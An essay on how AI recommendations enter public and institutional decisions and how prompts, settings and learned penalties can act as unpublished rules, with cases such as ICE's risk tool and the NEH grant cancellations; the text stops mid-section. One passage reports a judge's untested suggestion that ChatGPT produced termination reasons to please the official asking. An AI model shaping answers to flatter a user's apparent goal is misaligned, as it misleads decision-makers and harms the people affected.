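# Explaining AI-assisted institutional decisions to the people they affect, and keeping the rules public

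## How AI advice enters an institution's decisions

Public agencies, courts, employers, lenders and insurers decide who gets a subsidised flat, a loan or a job interview, and whose unemployment claim succeeds. Their staff increasingly consult the output of an AI system when they make these decisions. That output may be a score, a label, a place in a ranking or several paragraphs of prose. It is a *recommendation* once the institution uses it in deciding about someone, and the *affected person* is the applicant, claimant, worker or grantee whom the decision concerns. Usually the only part of the process she sees is the *notice*, the final letter or message that gives the decision, the reasons and the ways to challenge it. She cannot see the instructions, source documents and software settings that come between her application and the notice. Any of them can contain a *hidden rule*, a criterion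 that changes outcomes across many cases and that she could not have learned from published sources or from her notice.

Nobody can say exactly how often AI advice enters institutions' decisions, because the official counts measure AI systems, not decisions. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI of all kinds for 2025, 69 percent more than the year before. The agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, the label for systems whose output is the "principal basis" of a consequential decision. Uses of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 at 11 agencies, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

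Both figures probably miss much everyday use. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), does not require agencies to list each use of off-the-shelf commercial AI unless it is high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes an OMB official as saying that over three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The "principal basis" test is also hard to apply. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" when the AI only informs a human. In England, the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) reports that 83 percent of responding councils were using or exploring generative AI, compared with 20 percent for predictive AI.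 Only a third of councils responded, and most of the use was in back-office work.

### The file and the prompt

The following case is invented but combines features of existing systems. Ms Varga has two children and has spent the past month sleeping in her car and on her sister's sofa. She applies to her city's housing office, which has a handful of places in long-term supported housing and far more households asking for them.

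Ms Varga's file begins with an interview. An officer asks about income, health and where the family sleeps, then adds payslips and a doctor's note. Software already helps at this stage. *Cutting admin, not corners* (MHCLG Digital, 2026) describes a prototype developed by the English housing ministry's digital team with nine councils. It drafts a housing plan from the interview, answers officers' questions about the case file and finds similar cases. Officers must review and approve its output. Ms Varga's city goes further and asks for a recommendation on whom to house, which the prototype does not give.

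An asylum applicant knows what she said and what she handed over, but she does not see the officer's notes or the software's summary of the interview, which is the first place where a fact can drop out. In 2024 the UK Home Office piloted a language model that summarised asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run past 50 pages. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) estimates that this saved 23 minutes a case. Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker could use it and rejected 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions, but it covered cases from which the specialists had already removed the bad summaries, so the finding is weak evidence about a service without that check. The remaining summaries had no references to the transcript, so a decision-maker who doubted a line had to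 search for its source.

Applicants cannot do that checking themselves. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office does not tell applicants about the tool, gives them no way to see or correct the summary of their interview, and has refused to disclose the prompt. The briefing's lead author works for the Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation.

The *prompt* is all the text the model receives for a case. It starts with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the institution or its vendor writes once and sends with every case. The case material comes next, here Ms Varga's summary or her full file. Many systems also add *retrieved documents*, which are passages that a search program selects from policies, statutes or old decisions because they seem relevant. Nevada's unemployment agency gives its appeals tool this kind of material. Route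 Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes how the software compares a hearing transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law.

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete prompt for a choice very like the one about Ms Varga. The system prompt describes two services, emergency shelter and the scarcer transitional housing, and includes the assumption that no household is more likely to need help again after transitional housing than after a shelter. Data on two households follow. The final instruction is to return one household number for each service and nothing else, which leaves no room for a reason. The prompt mentions need and available resources but doesn't specify whether transitional housing should go to the household in the worst state or to the one most likely to stay housed afterwards.

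Whoever configured the software can read its system prompt, but Ms Varga cannot, and her caseworker may never have opened it. Caseworkers also type their own questions into chatbots, and outsiders seldom see those either. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* reports that one information request in Britain produced seven questions a minister had put to ChatGPT, and that the government then rejected broader requests as vexatious. The wording of such questions can matter a lot. In AlgorithmWatch's small tests, changing only the politician a text was meant to address sometimes reversed the chatbot's answer about which policy the evidence best supported.

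### From prompt to recommendation

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities come from training the model on a very large body of text, then on further examples and ratings of answers. To produce a reply, the software picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Picking tokens this way is called *sampling*, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely token.

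Suppose the reply depends on a single token, the number of the household that gets the place, and the model gives Ms Varga's household a probability of 0.4 and the other household 0.6. With plain sampling, two runs on the same file will disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). With the temperature close to zero, the model will pick the other household every time. The decision is just as close as before, but the consistent results hide this.

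Many newer models also write a *reasoning trace*, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including the trace, so the trace can change the answer. It resembles an official's working notes, but it may not reflect what produced the output (the question of *faithfulness*). An institution may store traces or discard them, and some vendors show customers only a summary.

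Pokharel and colleagues tested how stable such recommendations are. They had two small models compare pairs of real households from St. Louis, built a ranking from the comparisons, and then repeated the procedure. The correlation between the two rankings from the same model ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Unanswered questions were among the features most closely tied to a household's rank, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. The models were small even for 2025, and the procedure compares only a random 40 percent of the pairs, which may explain some of the disagreement. Larger models gave consistent answers when the researchers had them compare the same pair ten times.

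The models gave steady answers but did not agree with one another. When the researchers supplied only predictions of which household would return to homelessness services, seven of the eight larger models favoured the household at lower risk, while GPT-3.5 favoured the one at higher risk. For Ms Varga, this means the office's choice of vendor could decide a question of housing policy that no one there had discussed.

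Older decision tools, by contrast, use a fixed set of inputs. The questionnaire that St. Louis used, the VI-SPDAT, turns a fixed list of answers into points by a rubric set in advance, and anyone with the form and the rubric can recompute the total by hand. Although the score is easy to check, critics say the tool is biased against some groups and too crude for complicated needs. A *predictive model* learns its weights from past cases but still runs on fixed fields. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method in which each field has one weight, and auditors can read the weights.

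A language model has no fixed set of input fields to list. Everything in the prompt affects the probabilities it computes, including the phrasing of the doctor's note and the order of the documents. An outside company has usually trained the model, and Rystrøm and colleagues point out that the institution may then be unable to tell whether a bad result comes from the training data, the model's design or the prompt.

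### The official, the notice and the appeal

Ms Varga's recommendation, emergency shelter, now goes to an official, who sees it next to the summary and can open the full file if he has time. Nevada's unemployment appeals suggest how much time he might have. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, an AI tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, and the required human review can take another 10 to 30. The state's contract with Google requires nine in ten rulings to be correct in the judgment of staff, so the referee may have to catch errors in as many as one in ten. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to draw on all the documents. The agency's director says both faults are fixed. The agency does not need claimants' consent to use the tool.

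Governments tend to describe this arrangement as assistance. In an April 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the British minister Alex Norris said that the asylum summary tool aids casework and that decision-makers cannot use it to decide a claim. Alsherif and Deen reply that the tool generates the text a caseworker reads before deciding, and that no rule obliges the caseworker to check it against the transcript. Both descriptions can be accurate. If the summary of Ms Varga's interview omits the car, the official who signs the decision is free to disagree with the summary but has no reason to.

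He then has to give reasons, and software may draft those too. Bath & North East Somerset Council tells residents that in some services AI tools write the first version of notes or documents, which a qualified officer reviews, edits and approves. If the recommendation was only a household number, as in the St. Louis prompt, the reasons in the notice must have come from elsewhere, either from the official's own judgement or from a second run of a model that was given the outcome and the file and wrote a paragraph to fit. Ms Varga cannot tell which, because the notice is the only document the office sends her.

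When she asks for a review, she can submit new evidence and challenge the reasons she received, and the reviewing officer can read the file. The file will include the prompt, the retrieved documents, the model version and the model's original output only if someone saved them. A review can also repeat the original fault if the second officer works from the same summary, and Local Government Lawyer's *How AI could rewrite homelessness law* expects councils to consider AI for reviews as well as for first applications. In some places, the affected person may have no established way to appeal. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tabulation of the US data, finds that agencies report an established appeal process for 16 of their 445 high-impact systems. They describe 78 as in progress and 34 as not applicable, and leave 317 blank. Some of the systems left blank may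 have an appeal process, so the actual number could be higher than 16.

### What Ms Varga could want from an explanation

Two things are missing from her notice. The first is the set of general rules that raise or lower anyone's priority, including the system prompt, the documents that the search draws on and any consistent tendencies of the model that the office has found by testing. The second is an explanation of her own case, including which facts the office relied on and how they led to a shelter place. Rystrøm and colleagues make the same distinction between transparency, which opens the logic of decisions to public scrutiny, and explainability, which gives the people affected reasons they can contest. An office can supply either without the other. If it published its entire system prompt, Ms Varga would still not know that the summary had left out the nights in the car. If it instead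 sent her a careful letter about her own circumstances, she would not learn that unanswered questions lower every applicant's rank.

A person who wants to correct an error needs the facts the office relied on, in enough detail to spot what is missing, and preferably with a pointer to where each one came from in the interview. She may never need to know how the model works. To contest the decision she needs more, because the judgement may be wrong even if the facts are right. She has to know the rule, how the office applied it to her, and who can overturn the result.

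She might instead accept the decision and ask what would change it. She then needs a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. It helps only if it offers her *recourse*, a change within her power that would turn the refusal into an approval. "You would have qualified with a letter confirming that your sister cannot house you" offers her recourse, while "You would have qualified with a third child" does not, even if it is true.

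Or she might want to know whether the office treats like cases alike, say because a neighbour in a similar position got a flat. Even an honest account of her own case can't show this, so someone has to compare her result with those of similar households, or run her file again with one detail altered and see whether the recommendation changes (a *matched-pair test*). Ms Varga has neither the other files nor access to the model, so in practice auditors, journalists, advice organisations and courts have to do the checking, using the general rules and the records of many cases.

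## What counts as a hidden rule

Anyone looking for hidden rules in Ms Varga's housing office has to distinguish a rule from a guess or an official's bad mood. Lawyers had worked on much of this problem before public offices had software, because governments have always been able to tell their staff one thing and the public another.

### Secret rules in older law

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known account in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He invents a king, Rex, who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. From each failure Fuller draws a requirement that a system of rules must meet to count as law. One is that the ruler must publish the rules. Another, which Fuller calls congruence, is that officials must follow the rules as announced. Fuller knew that few people read statutes, but he thought publication worthwhile even if only one person in a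 hundred looked up the rules of their own trade, because other people copy the well informed and because the public cannot check whether officials follow unpublished rules.

An office that keeps its priority list secret fails only Fuller's requirement of publication. If it publishes one list and works from another, it also fails his requirement of congruence. The applicant is then worse off than if she had known nothing, because she prepares her case for the wrong test. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Fuller's requirements are principles of efficient rule-making and that a government can meet them while doing great injustice. Similarly, publishing a cruel or stupid rule doesn't improve it, though it does give people something to argue against.

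American courts reached a similar idea through the Freedom of Information Act. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the retailer Sears asked for internal memoranda in which lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board explained whether the Board should bring a complaint against an employer or a union. The Supreme Court ordered the Board to release the memoranda that closed a case without a complaint, because they gave the reasons for a final decision and were therefore part of the agency's "working law". The Board could withhold the memoranda that led to a complaint, because its lawyers wrote them to prepare for litigation. An agency may deliberate in private, but it has to disclose the standards it has settled on. A system prompt that an agency sends with every case looks much more like a settled standard than like deliberation. However, the Act applies only to federal agencies, so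 it does not require a bank or a private employer to disclose its rules.

From April 2006 to September 2008, the UK Home Office's published policy presumed in favour of releasing foreign prisoners who had served their sentences and were awaiting deportation, but its caseworkers followed an unpublished policy of detaining nearly all of them. In *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), a majority of the Supreme Court held the detention unlawful, and Lord Dyson wrote that officials at the highest level had deliberately concealed the policy. He also said that a department must publish whatever an affected person needs to know to make informed and meaningful representations before the decision. The two men who brought the case received £1 each because the court concluded that the Home Office would have detained them under the published policy anyway, so a hidden rule can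 be unlawful even if it made no difference to the person who challenges it.

In a separate line of cases, American courts have considered when guidance becomes a rule. Federal agencies must usually announce a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it, but they can issue guidance without doing so, which gives them a reason to label a rule as guidance. Courts therefore look for *binding practical effect*, and the label matters little. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the Food and Drug Administration had set a limit of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxin, a mould poison, in corn, and said that the figure only guided its own enforcement. The federal appeals court in Washington found that the agency treated the figure as binding and ruled that it should have invited comments first. The same court held in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000) that a document is binding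 for all practical purposes if the agency acts as if the document controls decisions in the field. This test applies whether or not the guidance is secret, and the corn limit was public.

### Software that acts as a rule

COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, uses the term code-driven law for legal norms or policies written in computer code. The clearest American example is the Risk Classification Assessment, software that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses when it arrests people it may deport. It weighs factors such as criminal history and ties to the community, and recommends whether to detain the person until the case is over. *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish 2018) reports that a 2009 study for ICE proposed risk assessment as a remedy for excessive detention, and that ICE was using the tool nationwide by January 2013.

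In early 2017, ICE's risk assessment tool could recommend detention, release, or referral to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed release from the list and changed the software to refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect by looking for a sudden break in officers' decisions at that date. He found that releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. A gradual hardening of attitudes inside ICE, which may well have been under way since the change of president in January, would not produce a sudden break on that date.

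Officers could have offset the change by overriding the tool more often, but they did so only slightly more, and their supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. Hausman also found that before the change, officers had rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain. In one study he cites, by contrast, criminal court judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. Unlike judges, ICE officers answer to the managers who configured the software, so the result may apply better to a housing office than to a court. Hausman's estimate of the drop covers the whole update, because he cannot separate the effect of removing the release option from the effect of changes ICE made to the flight-risk scores at the same time.

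ICE described the tool as advisory. "Final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers," a spokesman said in a statement quoted by the ABA Journal. That was formally correct, but releases still fell by half. Haim (2024) argues in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* that a bureaucracy can use algorithms to govern. The ICE update fits this description well because a software setting functioned as an order to the staff.

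People outside ICE learned of the change slowly. Reuters reported it in 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). The New York Civil Liberties Union asked ICE for records in July of that year and sued in December after months of almost no response (NYCLU). The Intercept reports that the records showed the option to recommend bond had disappeared as early as 2015, although ICE's spokesman had said in 2018 that the tool could still make recommendations on bond. Evans and Koulish (2020) describe *Manipulating Risk* as the first article to make the tool's method public, more than seven years after the tool went into nationwide use. Someone ICE arrested in July 2017 could not have known that even the lowest risk score would no longer lead the tool to recommend release.

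A less certain example comes from US disability benefits. The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) shaped the reasoning behind decisions but left every outcome available. Examiners in state offices worked through its screens, and the software turned their entries into a Disability Determination Explanation, which judges read if the claimant appealed. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), the software asked a series of questions about work if the examiner entered that the claimant was working, and followed a different path if not.

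The five steps that eCAT followed were already in the published regulations, but Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that the software's design could still act as a rule. If the screens make a lawful line of reasoning hard to use, that reasoning will not appear in the explanation, and a court that reads the explanation has no reason to ask why it is missing. His example is an update that stopped examiners from letting one regulation, Rule 204.00, dictate a decision. That rule generally leads to a refusal for people who can still do heavy work, so the block may even have helped some claimants. The block may also not have been hidden. The *Medical-Vocational Guidelines* in the Social Security Administration's public manual now include a section on using Rule 204.00 as a "framework", so the software may only have enforced a reading that a claimant's lawyer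 could look up.

Evidence that eCAT changed outcomes is suggestive at best. *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2011) sampled 500 claims that examiners had decided without a doctor's sign-off. Examiners allowed 39.1 percent of the 366 claims they had processed with eCAT and 50.0 percent of the 134 they had processed without it. That gap of eleven points is only slightly larger than the gap of nearly ten that chance alone could produce in samples this small. Nobody assigned claims to the tool at random, although the auditors found the two groups similar. In a separate sample of appeals, judges and staff attorneys allowed more of the claims with eCAT (73.4 percent) than of those without it (65.1 percent). The auditors thought the tool made examiners apply policy more consistently. They found 11 instances in which examiners skipped a required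 policy issue in claims without eCAT and none in claims with it.

Talbert writes as though examiners still use eCAT. According to a September 2024 archive note on the Social Security Administration's *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)*, eCAT no longer exists and DCPS has fully replaced it.

### A working definition and five cases

Talbert would treat software as a rule when officials have to use it in decisions about legally protected interests, when it limits the lawful reasoning they can use across cases, and when its output becomes part of the official record. This test is sensible for a court deciding whether an agency should have invited public comment, but it is too narrow for hidden rules in general. Employers and lenders don't have to invite public comment, and officials may follow a tool even when they are free to ignore it. The definition of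 a hidden rule used so far has three parts, and each needs a test.

A criterion counts as a hidden rule only if it operates across cases, so that the same feature would affect the next file in the same way. Random variation does not qualify. If a model names Ms Varga's household in four runs out of ten because of how it samples tokens, she has grounds for complaint, but the variation between runs follows no criterion that anyone could publish.

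A hidden rule also has to change outcomes, so that some decisions would have gone the other way without it. The comparison should use final decisions, because officials accept some recommendations and reject others, and ICE officers did so very unevenly. A criterion can pass this test without affecting everyone. About 90 percent of the people in ICE's decisions faced detention even before June 2017, and the update changed the result for roughly 5 in every 100.

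Finally, the people affected must be unable to find out the rule. Lord Dyson's standard in *Lumba* is helpful here because it concerns what a person needs to know while she can still influence the decision. By that standard, a rule that a civil liberties group obtains by lawsuit two years later was hidden when she needed it. A rule published in a dull technical manual is not hidden, on Fuller's reasoning that one informed reader can alert the rest, although the manual may be of little use to a claimant without a lawyer.

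Suppose the office handling Ms Varga's application refuses every household that scores below 8 and has never announced the figure. This cut-off is a hidden rule under any definition. If the office tells her in its notice that "you scored 7 and needed 8", the rule is no longer hidden from her and she can use it in a review. The next applicant still won't know about it unless the office publishes it.

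An *undefined word in a prompt* is harder to classify. Suppose the system prompt includes an instruction to give the flat to the household in greatest "need". Even if the office published that instruction, Ms Varga would not know whether "need" means the worst present hardship or the highest risk of future homelessness. The models in the St. Louis experiment gave different answers to a very similar question. When a model interprets the word the same way in file after file, that interpretation is the hidden rule, and publishing the prompt reveals only part of it. In 2025, US officials used a prompt with an undefined key term when choosing which humanities grants to cancel.

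The standard example of a *penalty that a model learned* is Amazon's abandoned hiring software. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* recounts how Amazon trained the model on a disproportionate number of men's applications, and the model came to mark down any CV containing the word "women's". If Amazon had relied on it, the penalty would have applied across cases and no applicant could have discovered it. The only doubt is whether a penalty that nobody intended should be called a rule.

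An *official's one-off judgement* is not a hidden rule, because it does not operate across cases. An official might disbelieve the letter from Ms Varga's sister because the signature looks odd. That may be unfair, and Ms Varga needs to hear the reason so that she can answer it, but the office has no rule to publish. If he routinely distrusts letters from relatives, he has a rule, even if he has never put it into words.

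*Confidential fraud indicators* pass all three tests for a hidden rule whenever a match stops or delays a payment. They meet the definition even though an agency may have good grounds for keeping them secret. Whether it should publish them depends on the harm publication would do. An agency that claims a justified exception should at least have to say that it uses such indicators, since otherwise nobody can ask it for the justification.

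### Whether a rule needs an author

The most serious argument against counting the Amazon penalty as a hidden rule comes from Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), which distinguishes a habit from a rule. Many people in a town may go to the cinema on Saturdays, but no one criticises a neighbour who stays at home. A rule exists when people treat the pattern as a standard and criticise departures from it. Nobody at Amazon thought the word "women's" should lower an applicant's score, and the developers tried to remove the effect. On this view the penalty was a defect rather than a rule, like a shop scale that reads 200 grams heavy. Calling it a rule attributes a policy to the machine and may understate the responsibility of the people who should have checked it.

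Treating every regularity in a language model's behavior as a rule would also make a duty to publish the rules impossible to meet in practice. The model responds to every word in its prompt, so there is no obvious limit to the number of regularities one could describe.

The distinction seems less important from the applicant's side. A woman who lists her university's women's chess club loses points on every application, just as she would if a manager had ordered the penalty, and she has the same interest in finding out. The employer also chose to use the model and can stop using it. The Regulatory Review extends this reasoning to public agencies, which under American law may not base decisions on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider. It argues that if an agency relied on a model that used such a factor, the agency relied on the factor too. This conclusion is slightly too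 strong, because an official who doesn't know about a penalty has not adopted it in any ordinary sense.

Courts sometimes judge a criterion by its effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court struck down an employer's diploma and test requirements because they disproportionately excluded Black workers and had not been shown to relate to job performance. It held that good intentions were no defence. Duke Power had written its requirements down, so the case doesn't settle whether a pattern that nobody wrote counts as a rule, but it does undercut the idea that a rule always requires intention. Requiring intention would also discourage institutions from testing their models, since one that never tested could truthfully say it had no hidden rules.

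A *learned regularity* (a consistent effect of some feature on a model's outputs that no one wrote down as an instruction) should count as a hidden rule when testing shows that it is stable and large enough to change decisions. This removes most of the endless list, because most features of a file never change a decision. Hart's distinction still matters for blame and for what the institution has to do. The Home Office could have published its detention policy at any time between 2006 and 2008 because its officials knew what it was, whereas a housing office has to find a learned penalty before it can publish or remove it. If the office then keeps using the model unchanged, it can no longer say that nobody intended the effect.

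### Why people are owed the rules at all

The legal cases rest on the assumption that people should be able to learn the rules that govern them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a moral argument for this in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Her argument starts from people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to further them within the institution. A person needs to know the rules so that she can plan, for instance by asking her sister for the right letter, and so that she can afterwards spot a mistake and hold somebody responsible for it. This interest is especially important in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, and a housing office is one of those for a family sleeping in a car.

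Vredenburgh then argues that opacity threatens this interest so seriously that people have a right to protection against it, in the form of explanations in terms of rules, both causal (how the rules led to this outcome) and normative (why these rules are justified). The right must also not overburden whoever has to honour it, and she argues that the burden is tolerable. That claim is the most open to dispute, because the burden depends on how much explanation the right demands. Telling Ms Varga the cut-off takes almost no effort, but explaining how a large language model arrived at each sentence of a recommendation might be beyond anyone at present.

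In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three co-authors argue that people who demand that AI reveal its inner workings apply a standard no human decision-maker meets. A judge explains her decisions in terms of beliefs and aims, and nobody asks what happened in her brain. Her stated reasons may leave out a prejudice she is unaware of. Juries usually give no reasons at all. Zerilli and his co-authors conclude that if we accept explanations at this level from people, we should accept them from machines too. Insisting on more, they warn, could deprive us of tools that decide better than we do.

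The history of eCAT offers them some support. In state offices that had missed the official training, most examiners decided the claim first and then, with no AI involved, filled in the screens to match. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found that the resulting document did not always contain the whole rationale.

The Regulatory Review answers that courts accept opaque human minds because they have no choice. Courts review an agency's procedures instead, and can rely on safeguards such as oaths of office and whistleblower protection. But an agency can choose whether to use AI, and a model takes no oath. The point about choice is sound. The point about safeguards is weaker when an official still signs the decision, because he has taken the oath and can blow the whistle if he can see what the model is doing.

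Zerilli and his co-authors make a good case against demanding the full mechanism, which Ms Varga never asked for. Their objection is much weaker against a demand for the rules. *Sears* and *Lumba* concerned memoranda and instructions that people wrote for other people, and both rulings came before public offices had language models. Asking a housing office for its cut-off, its system prompt and the tendencies it has found in its model holds AI to the standard that already applied to the staff.

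There is a reason to ask somewhat more of a model than of a caseworker. A caseworker who distrusts letters from relatives affects only his own caseload, while a model that discounts them affects every file in every office that has bought it. The office can also run a matched-pair test on the model, with and without the sister's letter, which it can't do with the caseworker because he would remember the letter.

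## Hidden rules in prompts and system settings

ICE's managers knew they were making policy when they removed release from their tool's options. But people who set up a language model can make policy without noticing, because the software applies an instruction that seemed minor when they typed it to every file.

Suppose an employee at Ms Varga's housing office spends an afternoon setting up the software that will recommend who gets supported housing. She picks a product, writes an instruction, decides which documents the software should send to the model and chooses what the answer should look like. She doesn't think of this as housing policy, and nobody asks the city council to approve it. The table lists where hidden rules can enter such a system, during setup or later.

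| Where the choice sits | How it can become a rule | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Prefer households likely to keep a tenancy" counts against everyone with old rent arrears | The full prompt, with the date of every change |
| Undefined term | The model reads "need" the same way in file after file, though nobody chose that reading | The prompt shows that a definition is missing; only the model's answers show the reading |
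| Answer format | The model may answer only "house" or "do not house", so doubtful cases all fall on one side | The prompt and the model's original outputs |
| Documents | The software sends the first ten pages of each file, and doctors' letters come last | A copy of the exact text the model received |
| Vendor's standing instructions | The vendor tells the model to avoid medical judgements, so it passes over diagnoses | The vendor's system prompt, if the contract entitles the office to see it |
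| Cut-off | Officers open only the files that score above 70 | The software settings, or a comparison of scores with decisions |
| Model version | A new version treats the same facts more strictly | The version number stored with each case, and old files rerun on the new version |

Outsiders rarely see these records, but in a dispute over American humanities grants, a court made the government hand over much of the file.

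### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholars, museums, archives and public programmes. In early April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. One grantee, Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing a book about a 1962 temple theft, says the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her university for her $60,000 grant. Learned societies, an authors' association and individual grantees sued. On 7 May 2026 the federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

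Under the NEH's normal procedure, outside experts review an application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens advises and the chair decides. The agency almost never took back a grant. An official with roughly two decades there could remember only a couple of terminations, and the ones he described involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the connection of each award made since January 2021 as low, medium, high or not applicable. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two young employees of the administration's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government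 or assessed a humanities project before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words on a list he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay", and had sorted grants under headings such as "Craziest Grants".

Fox then went back to the grants that NEH staff had rated as not applicable. For each one, he gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. He copied the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings and sent the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the acting chair.

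Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He read some of them and found them inadequate. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the stated rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. In the same email he conceded that the decision was Fox's to make. Cavanaugh later testified that he and Fox had both rejected McDonald's recommendation. Their lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years were kept.

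### How much one question decided

The words "at all" in Fox's question set the lowest possible threshold. NEH staff had been able to record a connection as weak, but Fox's question put the faintest connection in the same category as a project wholly devoted to diversity. It did so for grants in which the agency's own staff had found no connection.

Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and he testified that he was unsure how it understood the term. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for an edition of surviving Roman laws because the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law", and for old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. The pattern was clearer in hundreds of other answers, where McMahon found that the only ground was that a project concerned a particular race, gender or other protected trait. That pattern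 was the working definition of DEI, and someone who read only the prompt would not have known about it.

Two of the projects were for or about veterans. One was a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT answered "Yes" because the series recognised their contributions. The other brought veterans and other people in West Texas together to read war literature, and ChatGPT answered "No" because the project "focuses on veterans". That reason applies equally to the Chinese American project. The two answers suggest that ChatGPT was responding to ethnicity, though this was not a matched-pair test because the descriptions also differed in other ways.

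The odder answers are harder to interpret. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for termination, and supplied them to please him. This is possible, but the opinion describes no test of it, and a vague term combined with "at all" might produce the same results. The opinion also doesn't report that anyone ran the same descriptions twice, so some of the strangest labels could be arbitrary results of random sampling rather than of a rule. Rerunning the descriptions several times, with and without a definition of DEI, would help to separate these explanations.

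The answer format also gave ChatGPT no way to reply that a description had too little detail to judge. ChatGPT wrote its label before its reason, so the reason could not have influenced the label unless the model had produced a reasoning trace first. The limit of 120 characters, roughly twenty words, left room to name a theme but hardly any to weigh it against the rest of the project.

Fox and Cavanaugh relied on the spreadsheet descriptions, which Cavanaugh testified he considered thorough, and did not read the applications, the experts' reviews or the projects' websites. A grant's fate could therefore depend on the wording of its summary. A whaling museum had described its planned exhibition as "inclusive", and ChatGPT gave that word as its reason for answering "Yes". Applicants had good reason to use such language, because the statute that created the NEH directs it to support work reflecting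 the diversity of American culture and to give "particular regard" to institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented. Fox's question turned a published reason for funding a project into an unpublished reason for cancelling it. Fuller warned about this kind of gap between the rules an institution announces and those it applies.

It is less certain how many grants ended because of the question. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, so a "Yes" was enough to end it. A "No" gave little protection, because the officials also treated any award from the Biden years as suspect. McMahon writes that 1,057 grants ended because of the DEI label alone, but she also writes that the officials flagged the grants uniformly because they dated from the Biden administration. These statements are hard to reconcile. If the second is right, many of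 the 1,057 would have ended anyway, and the ChatGPT answers mainly supplied reasons for a decision the officials had largely made.

### The recorded reasons and the letters

Two entries from the spreadsheet show what the grantees could have learned. A foundation in Albany, New York, had a grant to restore the city's oldest surviving house from the Dutch colonial period. According to the recorded rationale, the project related to DEI "by preserving and celebrating the historic architecture and culture" of that period. Another grant supported a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, after the Civil War. The rationale was that the film "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights".

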